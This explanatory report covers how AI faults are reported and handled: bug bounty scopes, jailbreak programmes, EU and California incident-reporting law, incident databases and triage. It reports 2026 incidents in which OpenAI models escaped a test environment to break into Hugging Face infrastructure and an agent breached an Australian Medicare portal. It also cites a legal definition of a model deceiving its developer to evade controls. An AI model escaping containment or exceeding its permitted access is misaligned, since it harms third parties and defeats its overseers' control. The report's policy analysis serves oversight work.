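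Safe harbours appeared in 67% of policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the rest. Together, these figures imply that only about one vendor in five had a safe harbour.

To see whether policies matched the harms people report, the team looked at 320 incidents involving these vendors, up to 2024, in a public database. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of incidents, or 47% under another grouping in the same study, so content safety fell a little short of the majority the team claims. Another 29% involved attacks on AI systems or systems that lacked capability or robustness. The database depends heavily on news reports, so it probably overrepresents misinformation, which attracts publicity, and underrepresents security faults, which companies can repair quietly. Even so, content safety flaws, which companies were least willing to accept reports of, were not rare.

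### Four current programmes

The largest developers have clearer rules than most, and all four in the table keep faults in a model's content apart from the flaws they normally pay for:

| Company | What its public programme pays for | Where a content fault goes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, leaks of company secrets and ways around account restrictions; up to $7,500 | Unpaid feedback, with case-by-case exceptions |
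| Anthropic | Faults in its infrastructure and code | An email address for model safety |
| Google | Attacks that change or leak a user's data, extract a model or disable a service; up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | The feedback tools inside each product |
| Microsoft | Security flaws in its Copilot assistant; normally $250 to $30,000 | Its research portal, under "AI derived harm" |

OpenAI's programme, which opened in March 2026, is the only one of the four set up for safety problems that aren't security flaws. The figure for its maximum payment comes from SecurityWeek. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks but may pay for other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy. A researcher could argue that the dialect fault leads directly to harm, because wrong benefits advice costs people money, but would find it harder to name a specific remedy, because the fault may come from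 the training data.

Google judges reports to its AI bug bounty program by their consequences. It excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues as such, but pays the most for attacks that change a victim's account or data, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* gives a maximum of $30,000 rather than $20,000.

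Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* also excludes flaws in OpenAI's models, which researchers must report to OpenAI. But Microsoft's list of content issues has the most specific category for the dialect fault, fairness, which covers "reduced quality of service for individuals based on demographic characteristics". Microsoft rates the severity of security flaws from low to critical but marks content issues only as in or out of scope for investigation. Someone reading the queue therefore can't tell from the classification whether a fairness report concerns a rude reply or thousands of lost payments.

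OpenAI and Anthropic pay more for jailbreaks in programmes that people must apply to join. Both want universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of prompts, and focus on biological threats. OpenAI (2026) raised its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000, compared with a maximum of $15,000 in 2024.

Participants give up much of their freedom to publish. Anthropic's non-disclosure agreement bars them from disclosing jailbreaks without the company's permission, even after it has fixed them. OpenAI also requires a non-disclosure agreement, which in its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) covered every prompt, response, finding and message. Secrecy is easy to justify while a method for obtaining dangerous biological information still works, but harder once the flaw is fixed, because publishing it could help other developers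 learn from it and the public judge how well the safeguards had held.

Anthropic's public bug bounty promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. It supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for written confirmation first, and the policy itself sets no deadline for that confirmation. Researchers may report similar flaws to other companies, which helps when several models share a weakness.

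Legal protection also depends on the details of each company's terms. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who follow its rules in good faith, but reserves the right to decide who has done so. It is unclear whether this promise covers tests of a model's answers, since these are outside the programme's scope. A 2024 version of OpenAI's security programme explicitly gave a safe harbour to research on model issues, even though it didn't pay for them. Microsoft has a separate legal safe harbour for its bounty programmes. Google's legal terms are on its programme's rules page and are worth checking before testing its products.

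### Should content faults be in scope?

Companies give several reasons for excluding content faults. In the policies that Piao and colleagues read, eight vendors said these faults had too little demonstrable impact, and seven said they were expected behaviour for a model. Five said researchers couldn't reproduce them consistently, four considered the risk low, and two said they couldn't patch them. OpenAI argued in 2023 that safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs", according to TechTarget. A bounty pays for each separate flaw, and a model can produce an unlimited number of wrong answers. A company that paid for each one might also receive more reports than it could read.

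The objection about reproducibility is the easiest to answer, because a researcher can report a failure rate. The lack of a patch is a more serious objection, but a report can still be useful without one. The Government Digital Service couldn't retrain the model behind GOV.UK Chat, for example, but it reduced the number of unanswered questions by having the chatbot ask for clarification.

Another reason Google gives for rejecting jailbreak reports is that jailbreaks affect only the user's own session. Microsoft likewise excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker. This makes sense in security, where the person typing may be the attacker and the company wants to protect everyone else. But with the benefits chatbot, the user is the one who loses money, and a rule that counts only harm to other people excludes that loss.

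Piao and colleagues compare AI companies with the makers of spell-checkers, whom nobody expects to stop their products from correcting the spelling in abusive or false text. On this view, AI flaws fit into existing policies, but people's expectations of how much harm companies should prevent have changed. However, a chatbot, unlike a spell-checker, writes the advice that a claimant relies on.

The private jailbreak programmes show that a bounty can work for content if the company defines the test. Anthropic gives participants a set of harmful questions and grades the answers for detail and accuracy, so both sides know what counts as success. A benefits office could do something similar for ordinary errors. To reward finding a pattern of errors rather than a single bad answer, it might publish 200 questions with agreed answers and pay anyone who finds a natural way of rewording them that raises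 the error rate by 20 percentage points.

Longpre and Appel would extend bounties to safety flaws. Piao and colleagues recommend a smaller step, which is that companies at least accept reports about content, track the trends and share data with outside researchers. This avoids most of the objections, which are reasons not to pay for reports of content faults and don't justify refusing to accept them.

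### Protection for evaluators under the EU code

Everything described so far depends on each company's own rules, but the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a common standard for the most advanced models. Developers can sign the code voluntarily as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The relevant rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers systemic risks, broadly the large-scale dangers posed by the most capable models. The chapter was written on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations.

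After releasing such a model, a company that has signed the code must give an "adequate number" of independent outside evaluators free access to it, as one of several ways of monitoring the model in use. Evaluators get the most capable version on the market, the model's written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards, which lets them separate what the model can do from what its safeguards prevent. The company must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators and may not train on their tests without permission. It is exempt from these requirements if the model counts as at least as safe as a comparable one under the code's rules.

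The company also may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. "Technically" would presumably cover closing an account, which a promise not to sue leaves open. Evaluators keep this protection if they:

- don't deliberately disrupt the service without permission;
- don't deliberately access or misuse users' confidential data in breach of EU law, and delete any they come across as soon as the law allows;
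- don't deliberately use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety;
- don't use their findings to threaten anyone, although publishing on an agreed timetable doesn't count as a threat;
- follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws.

That procedure must bar the company from delaying or blocking publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only if it is "exceptionally necessary", for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

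The exception could be narrow or wide, depending on how companies use it. If evaluators find a working method for extracting instructions for a biological weapon, there is a good case for waiting longer. The case is weaker if they want to publish only that the safeguards failed in 40 out of 100 tests, without the method, because that would embarrass the company but give an attacker little help. The code names no one to settle disagreements about this and sets no maximum for the extension. Evaluators can protect themselves by agreeing with the company in advance which results they may publish after 30 business days, even if the method has to stay secret.

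The code would not have helped Harvey and colleagues, because it protects evaluators whom companies have selected to study systemic risks, and a shopping chatbot's trouble with a missing verb is not a systemic risk. A researcher who finds the same fault in a benefits chatbot can rely only on the deployer's own safe harbour, if the deployer has one.

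## Passing reports to developers and authorities, and what the law requires

When a deployer passes a report to the developer, one of them may also have to tell an authority. Every handover can lose information the next organisation needs.

### One complaint and three handovers

Suppose a benefits office in an EU country buys an AI system that reads claim forms and works out payments. On 3 March a claimant writes, "My brother staying with me until April." Because the sentence lacks the word "is", the system counts the brother as a permanent member of the household and cuts the claimant's payment.

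On 28 April the claimant complains that the office has the wrong details about her household. She doesn't know that software read her form. Her caseworker could easily correct the payment and close the case as an ordinary mistake. To recognise a fault in the AI system, the caseworker has to know that the system made the assessment.

The office reports the case to the developer on 20 May, 78 days after the system read the form. If the developer deletes its logs after 30 days, nobody can see how the system reached its answer. If the developer released a new version in April, its engineers may run the form through that version, get the right result and close the report. A caseworker who summarises the complaint may also hide the fault by adding the missing verb and writing "Her brother is staying until April".

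The developer may then have to inform an authority. The developer can explain how the system misread the form, but only the office knows how many claimants lost money and whether any fell behind on rent. Without those facts, the authority could mistake a serious fault for a minor one.

| Handover | What it can lose | What prevents the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant to office | The connection between the mistake and the AI system | A notice that AI helped make the decision, and a reference number that leads to the log |
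| Office to developer | The log | A duty on both organisations to keep logs for at least six months |
| Office to developer | The model version | A contract term that the developer records the version with each decision and keeps old versions for testing |
| Office to developer | The claimant's exact words | A contract term that the office sends the original text, with names and numbers removed |
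| Developer to authority | The number of people affected and what it cost them | A contract term that the office supplies these facts within two working days |

The EU's AI Act will require the notice and the logs from December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the office has to write them into the contract as well. A small deployer that buys on standard terms may be unable to change the contract, but it can still keep its own copy of each input and output and ask the developer which version was running on a given day.

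### Voluntary standards

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, lists results that an organisation should aim for. Several of them concern outside feedback:

- GOVERN 5.1 asks for policies to collect, prioritise and use feedback from people outside the team that developed or deployed the system. The benefits office would need a way to take the claimant's complaint.
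- GOVERN 5.2 asks for a regular way to build "adjudicated feedback" into the system's design. Someone has to examine the complaint and decide what it shows before it reaches the designers.
- MEASURE 3.3 asks for processes through which users and affected communities can report problems and appeal outcomes. The organisation should include the results in its measures of the system, so the misread form would count as an error alongside any errors in testing.
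- MANAGE 4.1 asks for a monitoring plan after release that covers input from users, appeals, incident response and the system's eventual withdrawal.

These items give no deadlines and don't list what a deployer should send to a developer, so an office could satisfy all of them and still forward the tidied-up sentence.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for how organisations manage AI, and independent auditors can certify that an organisation meets them. Its control on reporting concerns (A.3.3) calls for a process through which people can raise concerns about the organisation's role in an AI system. The guidance on this control is mainly about staff and contractors, and recommends confidential or anonymous reporting and protection from reprisals. Control A.8.3 calls for a way for outsiders to report a system's harmful effects, and A.8.4 calls for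 a plan to tell users about incidents.

An organisation can leave out a control if it documents its reasons, so a certificate doesn't prove that the public can report problems. A deployer can check whether a developer has adopted A.8.3 by asking for its statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has adopted.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's main reporting duties cover "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits, so the claims system in the example would qualify. A chatbot that only gives general advice about benefits probably would not, even if its wrong answers cost people more money.

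The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the office, as the deployer, to monitor the system and give the developer relevant information. If the office has reason to think that the system poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the developer and the authority without undue delay and stop using the system. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the developer, then the authority. If it can't reach the developer, it takes over the developer's duty to report. The office must also tell people that it is using AI to help make decisions about them. It must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, so in the example it would keep the 3 March log until at least early September.

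Article 72 requires the developer to actively collect and analyse data, including data from deployers, on how the system performs throughout its life. The Act calls this post-market monitoring, and a developer that only waits for complaints would not meet the requirement.

Article 73 requires the developer to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to:

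- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One wrongly reduced payment would probably not meet this definition. But EU law bans ethnic discrimination in social protection, and if the system makes more mistakes with a dialect that one ethnic group mostly speaks, the same complaint could be part of a serious incident. To find out, someone has to compare it with other complaints or test the system with and without the verb. The office has the complaints and the developer can run the test, so both could fail to realise that they have something to report.

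The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the developer at most 15 days to report a serious incident, and less time for the most serious ones. The developer can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The 15 days start when the developer "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, but it isn't clear when the deployer's knowledge counts. If it does count and the deployer takes 12 days to tell the developer, the developer has only three days left to report. A contract that requires the deployer to pass on possible serious incidents within two working days would avoid this problem.

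After reporting, the developer must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authority before changing the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This rule can conflict with the need for a quick repair, but the developer can reduce the conflict by saving a complete copy of the faulty version and informing the authority before installing the fix. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

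Some reports go to the European Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. With some exceptions, this happens when the same company or group develops both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office then informs the authority in the country where the developer or its legal representative is based. People can also complain directly to an authority under Article 85, so the claimant doesn't have to rely on the office to pass on her complaint.

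In September 2025, the European Commission published a draft guide and a reporting form for serious AI incidents (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. To do this, authorities need enough detail to see when two reports concern the same fault.

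### Which duties apply now

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026:

| Rule | Who has the duty | Date from which it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
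| Article 72 | Developers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026, which the Omnibus left unchanged |
| Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026, which the Omnibus left unchanged |
| Article 55 | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

Articles 72 and 73 already formally require developers of high-risk systems to monitor them and report serious incidents, but they may not bind many developers yet. The Omnibus also delayed Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. Under Article 111, the Act's rules for high-risk systems cover a system that reaches the market before the new dates only if its design later changes significantly.

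Law firms describe the scope of the delay differently. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes it as covering only the sections of the Act that contain Articles 6 and 26. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes it more broadly, giving the new dates for "obligations for high-risk AI systems". Cuatrecasas' description is closer to the wording of the law, but in practice the delay may also affect other high-risk obligations. A developer that sold its system in 2026 could argue that it has no duty under Article 73, though a court might disagree.

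Developers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply no later than 2 August 2030, however old the system is. The benefits office in the example might therefore use the same system for almost four more years before the law clearly required anyone to report its serious incidents.

The Omnibus also changed the rules on monitoring plans. The original Article 72, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the Commission to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Developers still need a plan but can choose its format. This suits companies that already monitor their products in other ways, but authorities will find it harder to compare plans.

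### The EU code for the most advanced models

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have their own duties under Article 55, including reporting serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. These duties apply whether or not anyone uses their models in a high-risk system. Many of these developers have signed the EU's code of practice, which covers the duties in more detail. The Commission can enforce them from August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

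Measure 3.5 of the code requires companies to monitor their models after release. It gives eleven examples of how to do so:

1. collecting feedback from end users;
2. offering reporting channels, which may be anonymous;
3. providing forms for reporting incidents;
4. paying bug bounties;
5. setting up community-led evaluations and public leaderboards;
6. talking frequently with affected people;
7. watching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media for patterns of use;
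8. supporting research on the model by academics, regulators and others;
9. logging and analysing inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy;
10. collecting information on breaches of the model's usage rules and any incidents that follow;
11. monitoring things that outsiders can't see, such as a model's hidden reasoning.

A company has to consider these methods but doesn't have to use all of them, so it could rely mostly on its own logs and hear little from affected people. The measure's firmest requirement is access for independent evaluators, along with protection from retaliation. The measure covers only systemic risks, so it wouldn't cover the claimant's complaint about her household.

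For serious incidents, the code adds a duty to look beyond the company's own channels. Companies must review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users and the companies that build on their models how to report incidents directly. The code's deadlines match those of Article 73 except for cybersecurity:

| What the AI system led to | Article 73 | EU code |
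|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

The first report under the code must include the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The company then updates the report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must analyse the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident. This would prevent much of the loss in the benefits example, but only for incidents that qualify.

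### California's reporting channel

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also covers developers of the most advanced models. Anyone can use its reporting channel, but it accepts only "critical safety incidents". These are:

- tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or stealing or gaining unauthorised access to them, if this results in death or injury;
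- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Developers must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public may also report incidents but don't have to.

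By May 2026, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page linked to a secure portal where developers and the public could submit confidential reports. The form requires the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. An outsider may find the last two hard to answer. For example, someone who sees a model attack a company's network can describe the attack but probably can't tell whether the model had escaped from an internal test.

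Confidentiality may encourage companies to report honestly, but it keeps other deployers from learning about a fault. People can't obtain the reports through public records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). Members of the legislature and the governor can see them, possibly with trade secrets removed. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. The summary must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack.

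With so few developers covered and such a narrow definition, the first summary could contain few or no incidents. A count of zero would be hard to interpret because it could mean that nothing serious happened, that serious events didn't fit the definition, or that nobody reported them.

New York and Illinois will have similar laws from the beginning of 2027. Both shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Fischer and Presta add that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report when AI agents escape their developers' control, and that no known case has clearly met the states' definition.

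### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI Office, and allowed an outside investigation. By mid-October the AI Office had judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened its own investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. Euronews covered the case under the headline *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

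Lawyers and analysts disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. Fischer and Presta say the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably didn't cover it, because it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but they aren't binding. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

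The answer is clearer for companies that have signed the code, such as OpenAI. The code lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately and covers a model's entire life, including internal tests. But a company that hasn't signed could rely on the Act's narrower definition. Even a company that has signed must first decide whether a breach was "serious". Suppose a model breaks into another company's test server, reads nothing important and leaves after an hour. The model's developer could reasonably call this minor, although the same model might do far more damage on another server.

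The AI Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on an incident known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

The AI Office can learn of near misses by a slower route. Under the code, a company must update its safety report on a model if a near miss seriously undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. But the company again makes that judgement itself, and the deadlines for reporting serious incidents don't apply.

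The other case shows the uses and limits of a reporting deadline. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

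Reporting deadlines start when a company discovers an incident. If the delay was 90 days, and OpenAI knew about the breach for the last 30, a five-day deadline would have cut the delay to 65 days. Only better monitoring of its agents could have shortened the first 60 days.

Even a deadline might not have helped Australia, because the European and Californian rules require reports to regulators, not to the organisation that the AI system has harmed. The AI Office or California could have received a prompt report while the people running the Medicare portal still knew nothing. Countries could require developers to notify victims directly. Until they do, an organisation that runs important systems can publish a security contact that someone checks every day. A developer that finds a breach can phone as well as write, and keep trying until a named person confirms receiving the report.

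### Public incident databases

Most of these official reports are confidential, so deployers and researchers often rely on public databases. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors group together reports about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically finds incidents in news coverage.

These databases are useful for learning what can go wrong. A benefits office planning to buy a claims system could search for other agencies' failures, read about Michigan's false fraud findings, and ask the developer how its system treats irregular earnings. The databases also cover incidents that the developer and deployer never disclosed, and can show that problems in different countries involve the same product.

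But the number of entries doesn't show how often AI systems cause harm. Suppose 1,000 harmful incidents happen in each of two years, and journalists cover 2% of them in the first year and 5% in the second. A database that relies on news coverage will add 20 entries in the first year and 50 in the second, a 150% rise, although the number of incidents hasn't changed. The claimant's misread form would probably never appear, because her caseworker corrected it and no journalist heard about it.

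Entries also differ in scale. One might describe a single offensive answer, while another covers all of Michigan's tens of thousands of false fraud findings. Calculating a rate from the number of incidents requires knowing how much people use AI. If incidents double while use grows fourfold, the number of incidents per use halves.

Comparing two databases can give a rough estimate of how many incidents they miss. If one contains 200 incidents, the other contains 150, and 30 appear in both, then the second contains 15% of the first one's incidents. If it also contains 15% of all incidents, the total is about 150 / 0.15 = 1,000. This method assumes that each database collects incidents independently of the other. In practice both rely on the news, so they tend to include the same well-publicised cases, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

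A deployer still needs to grade a random sample of outputs to find out how often its own system fails, but the databases can help it decide which mistakes to look for.

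## Sorting reports, choosing fixes and replying

Once a report reaches an organisation that can fix the fault, someone has to decide whether the fault is real, how much it matters and what to change. Software teams call this triage. *Automated Bug Triaging using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a maintainer verifies each report, looks for duplicates, sets a severity and assigns a developer. With AI systems, someone also has to estimate how often the fault occurs, because a model's answers vary.

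### The procedure

| Step | What staff do | What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Acknowledge | Confirm receipt and give a reference number | An automatic reply goes out, but nobody reads the report | Reporters write again to ask what happened |
| 2. Remove duplicates | Link reports of the same fault and keep every reporter's contact details | Staff merge two different faults and fix only one | Some reporters say the problem continues |
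| 3. Reproduce | Run the original wording many times on the version the reporter used | Staff try once, or use a newer version | Staff close many reports as "could not reproduce", and similar ones keep arriving |
| 4. Rate severity | Judge the worst harm that the evidence supports | Staff copy the reporter's own rating | Almost everything is "high" |
| 5. Estimate how common it is | Grade a random sample of conversations | Staff count reports instead | Priorities follow the news |
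| 6. Assign an owner | Name one person who can change the faulty part | The report goes to a team that can't change it | The report moves between teams and has no due date |
| 7. Fix | Choose the change that suits the cause | The fix covers only the reported wording | Rewordings of the question still fail |
| 8. Test | Check the fault, its variants and unrelated questions | The test measures general quality instead of the fault | Test scores rise while complaints continue |
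| 9. Reply | Tell every reporter the outcome | Only the first reporter hears back | People stop reporting, or go to a journalist |

Staff should check each report for signs of danger when it arrives. If someone may get hurt, staff should switch off the relevant feature before doing anything else.

A small team can follow such a procedure quickly while reports are few. The seven-person security team for curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations, was receiving three or four reports a week when lead developer Daniel Stenberg described its work (Stenberg, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, 2025). On average, someone replied within an hour. Assessing a report took from a few hours to several days, and most reports did not concern security. For valid reports, the team and the reporter agreed on a severity and worked out a first patch together, which also helped the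 team check that it had understood the flaw.

### Grouping and summarising with language models

Organisations with more feedback than staff can read increasingly use language models to sort it. Google's product surveys bring in hundreds or thousands of written comments a month in a single product area, and many went unused because reading them took too long. *Automatic, Real-time Classification of User Feedback Using Large Language Models* (Maddock, Leitner and Wu, 2026) describes a system in which staff write a short description of each category and Google's Gemini model assigns every new comment to one. Anyone on the team can improve the sorting by rewriting a description. But the model may label the same comment differently on different days, and Maddock and colleagues know of no other reliable way to measure its accuracy than to compare its labels with those people have assigned by hand.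 They also warn that researchers who stop reading comments lose their feel for what users are saying.

Summaries need even more checking. At the software company SAP, Loop, Bertram and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback*, asked a model to summarise all the comments on a product. It gave too much weight to complaints and often included claims that no comment supported. They then asked for separate positive and negative summaries, but the positive one could say that many users found a product easy to use while the negative one said that many did not, and neither showed which group was larger.

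The chosen method first sorts comments by topic. The model then summarises only topics with at least four comments, and lists the comments behind each summary so that staff can check the summary for errors. If a product has fewer than 20 comments, people read them instead. But the sorting still misses many comments. SAP's classifier finds only 65% of the comments about errors, so a manager who reads only the comments it finds would miss about a third.

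Loop and colleagues also suggest using topics to check whether a fix worked. For example, the share of comments about slowness should fall after engineers speed up a product. The team should also count those comments, because the share can fall while the number stays the same. If 100 of 1,000 comments are about slowness one month and 100 of 2,000 the next, the share has halved with no drop in complaints.

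Merging comments is riskier than labelling them. The system in *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (2026) uses a model to combine redundant or conflicting comments and turn feedback into short factual statements. If one claimant writes that the savings limit is £16,000 and another writes that there is no limit, both could be right about different benefits, and a merged statement would be wrong for one of them.

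A comment may also express a preference that shouldn't change the system for everyone. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They used a model to screen negative feedback from real conversations, and it classified only 48% of that feedback as something that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

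For software bugs, models already do much of the sorting well. *TianoForge* (2026) tested automated triage on 37 issues from a firmware project. The software processed them all in about seven minutes, whereas manual triage had taken almost 11 days on average. This comparison overstates the software's advantage, because most of those 11 days was probably waiting time. The best model assigned 97% of the issues correctly. Another model found duplicates with no false matches, but the test contained only two duplicate pairs. Recognising invalid reports was the hardest task.

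### Floods of AI-written reports

AI has made reports much cheaper to write than to check. In the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) quoted an example from Contrast Security, a software company. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, not including the cost of fixes.

During 2025, curl received growing numbers of reports of functions and crashes that didn't exist. The project ended its bug bounty on 1 February 2026 and stopped taking reports through HackerOne. It went back to HackerOne in March because its alternative, GitHub, had not worked well enough. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the invented reports had practically stopped, that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and that 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities.

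Ending the payments may have discouraged some careless reporters, but better AI tools probably explain most of the change. More than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend to Stenberg, though not all of them had ended a bounty in February.

Accurate reports were harder for the curl team to manage than invented ones, because the team couldn't dismiss them. In October curl received about ten new reports a day for several days, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. The project decided that from 26 October people should report flaws of low or medium severity in public, and only high and critical ones in private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) hoped outsiders would help assess reports and check fixes, but acknowledged that attackers would have slightly longer to exploit the published flaws. Over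 the previous few years, the team had quickly rated more than 90% of submissions below high severity.

A batch of 45 reports in November shows what such a flood contains. They came from a free scanning service run by Anthropic, which curl had asked to join, and all 45 claimed to describe vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the results:

| The team's verdict | Reports |
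|---|---|
| A vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| An ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about. That is a good reason to reproduce a fault before accepting anyone's fix. Stenberg also noticed that AI tends to find bugs that no user has run into. A claimant's complaint, by contrast, comes from someone who was using the system.

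On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through the bug bounty for its open-source software because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). It still accepts reports about the software supply chain and plans to announce a new format in early 2027. Google had complained of invented bugs and trivial findings as early as March, according to Keverenge's *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (2026).

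Google's description seems to differ from Stenberg's, possibly because the two count reports differently. Stenberg calls the reports to curl accurate because most describe a real bug. If "valid" means that a report describes a vulnerability, about 85% of curl's reports were also invalid.

Closing the benefits chatbot's reporting channel would keep out claimants as well as AI-written reports. The team could instead limit how many open reports one person may have, as curl now does with proposed code changes. It could also ask for a short summary in the reporter's own words. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says that good reports begin with one, while AI-written reports are repetitive and run to hundreds of lines. He adds that AI often produces good demonstrations of a flaw, so a team can reasonably ask researchers for one, though it shouldn't require one from a claimant.

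### Rating severity

Security teams often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns eight judgements, such as whether an attacker needs an account, into a score from 0 to 10. *CORTEX* (2025) cites research that found it a poor fit for AI systems, whose behaviour can vary or drift. It also has little to say about a claimant who loses money when there was no attacker. The benefits team could define its own levels:

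- Critical: someone could die or suffer serious injury.
- High: someone loses money, a home or a legal right, and the office can't fully restore it.
- Medium: someone suffers a loss that the office can put right.
- Low: someone loses time or gets a confusing answer.

Language models tend to rate the severity of bug reports too high. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, asked eight models to score 240 bug bounty reports and compared their ratings with the ones companies and researchers had agreed on. Without extra training, the models chose the correct level for just under 50% of reports at best, while always answering "medium" would have been right for 39%. Every combination of model and prompting method rated at least 45% of the reports too high. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports.

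The models included GPT-4o and others that developers have since replaced, so newer ones may do better. But Feng and colleagues also found the problem in a newer model. One report showed only that a user could change an account's email address without a password. The model inferred that an attacker could take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed, and scored the report 6.1. When the researchers separated what the reporter had observed from what the reporter had claimed, the score fell to 4.2. They tried this on only four reports, three of which had conflicting published human ratings.

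Models repeatedly mistook harm that could happen for harm that had happened, and wrongly assumed the worst when information was missing. A triage form with separate boxes for what happened and what might happen can help both people and models.

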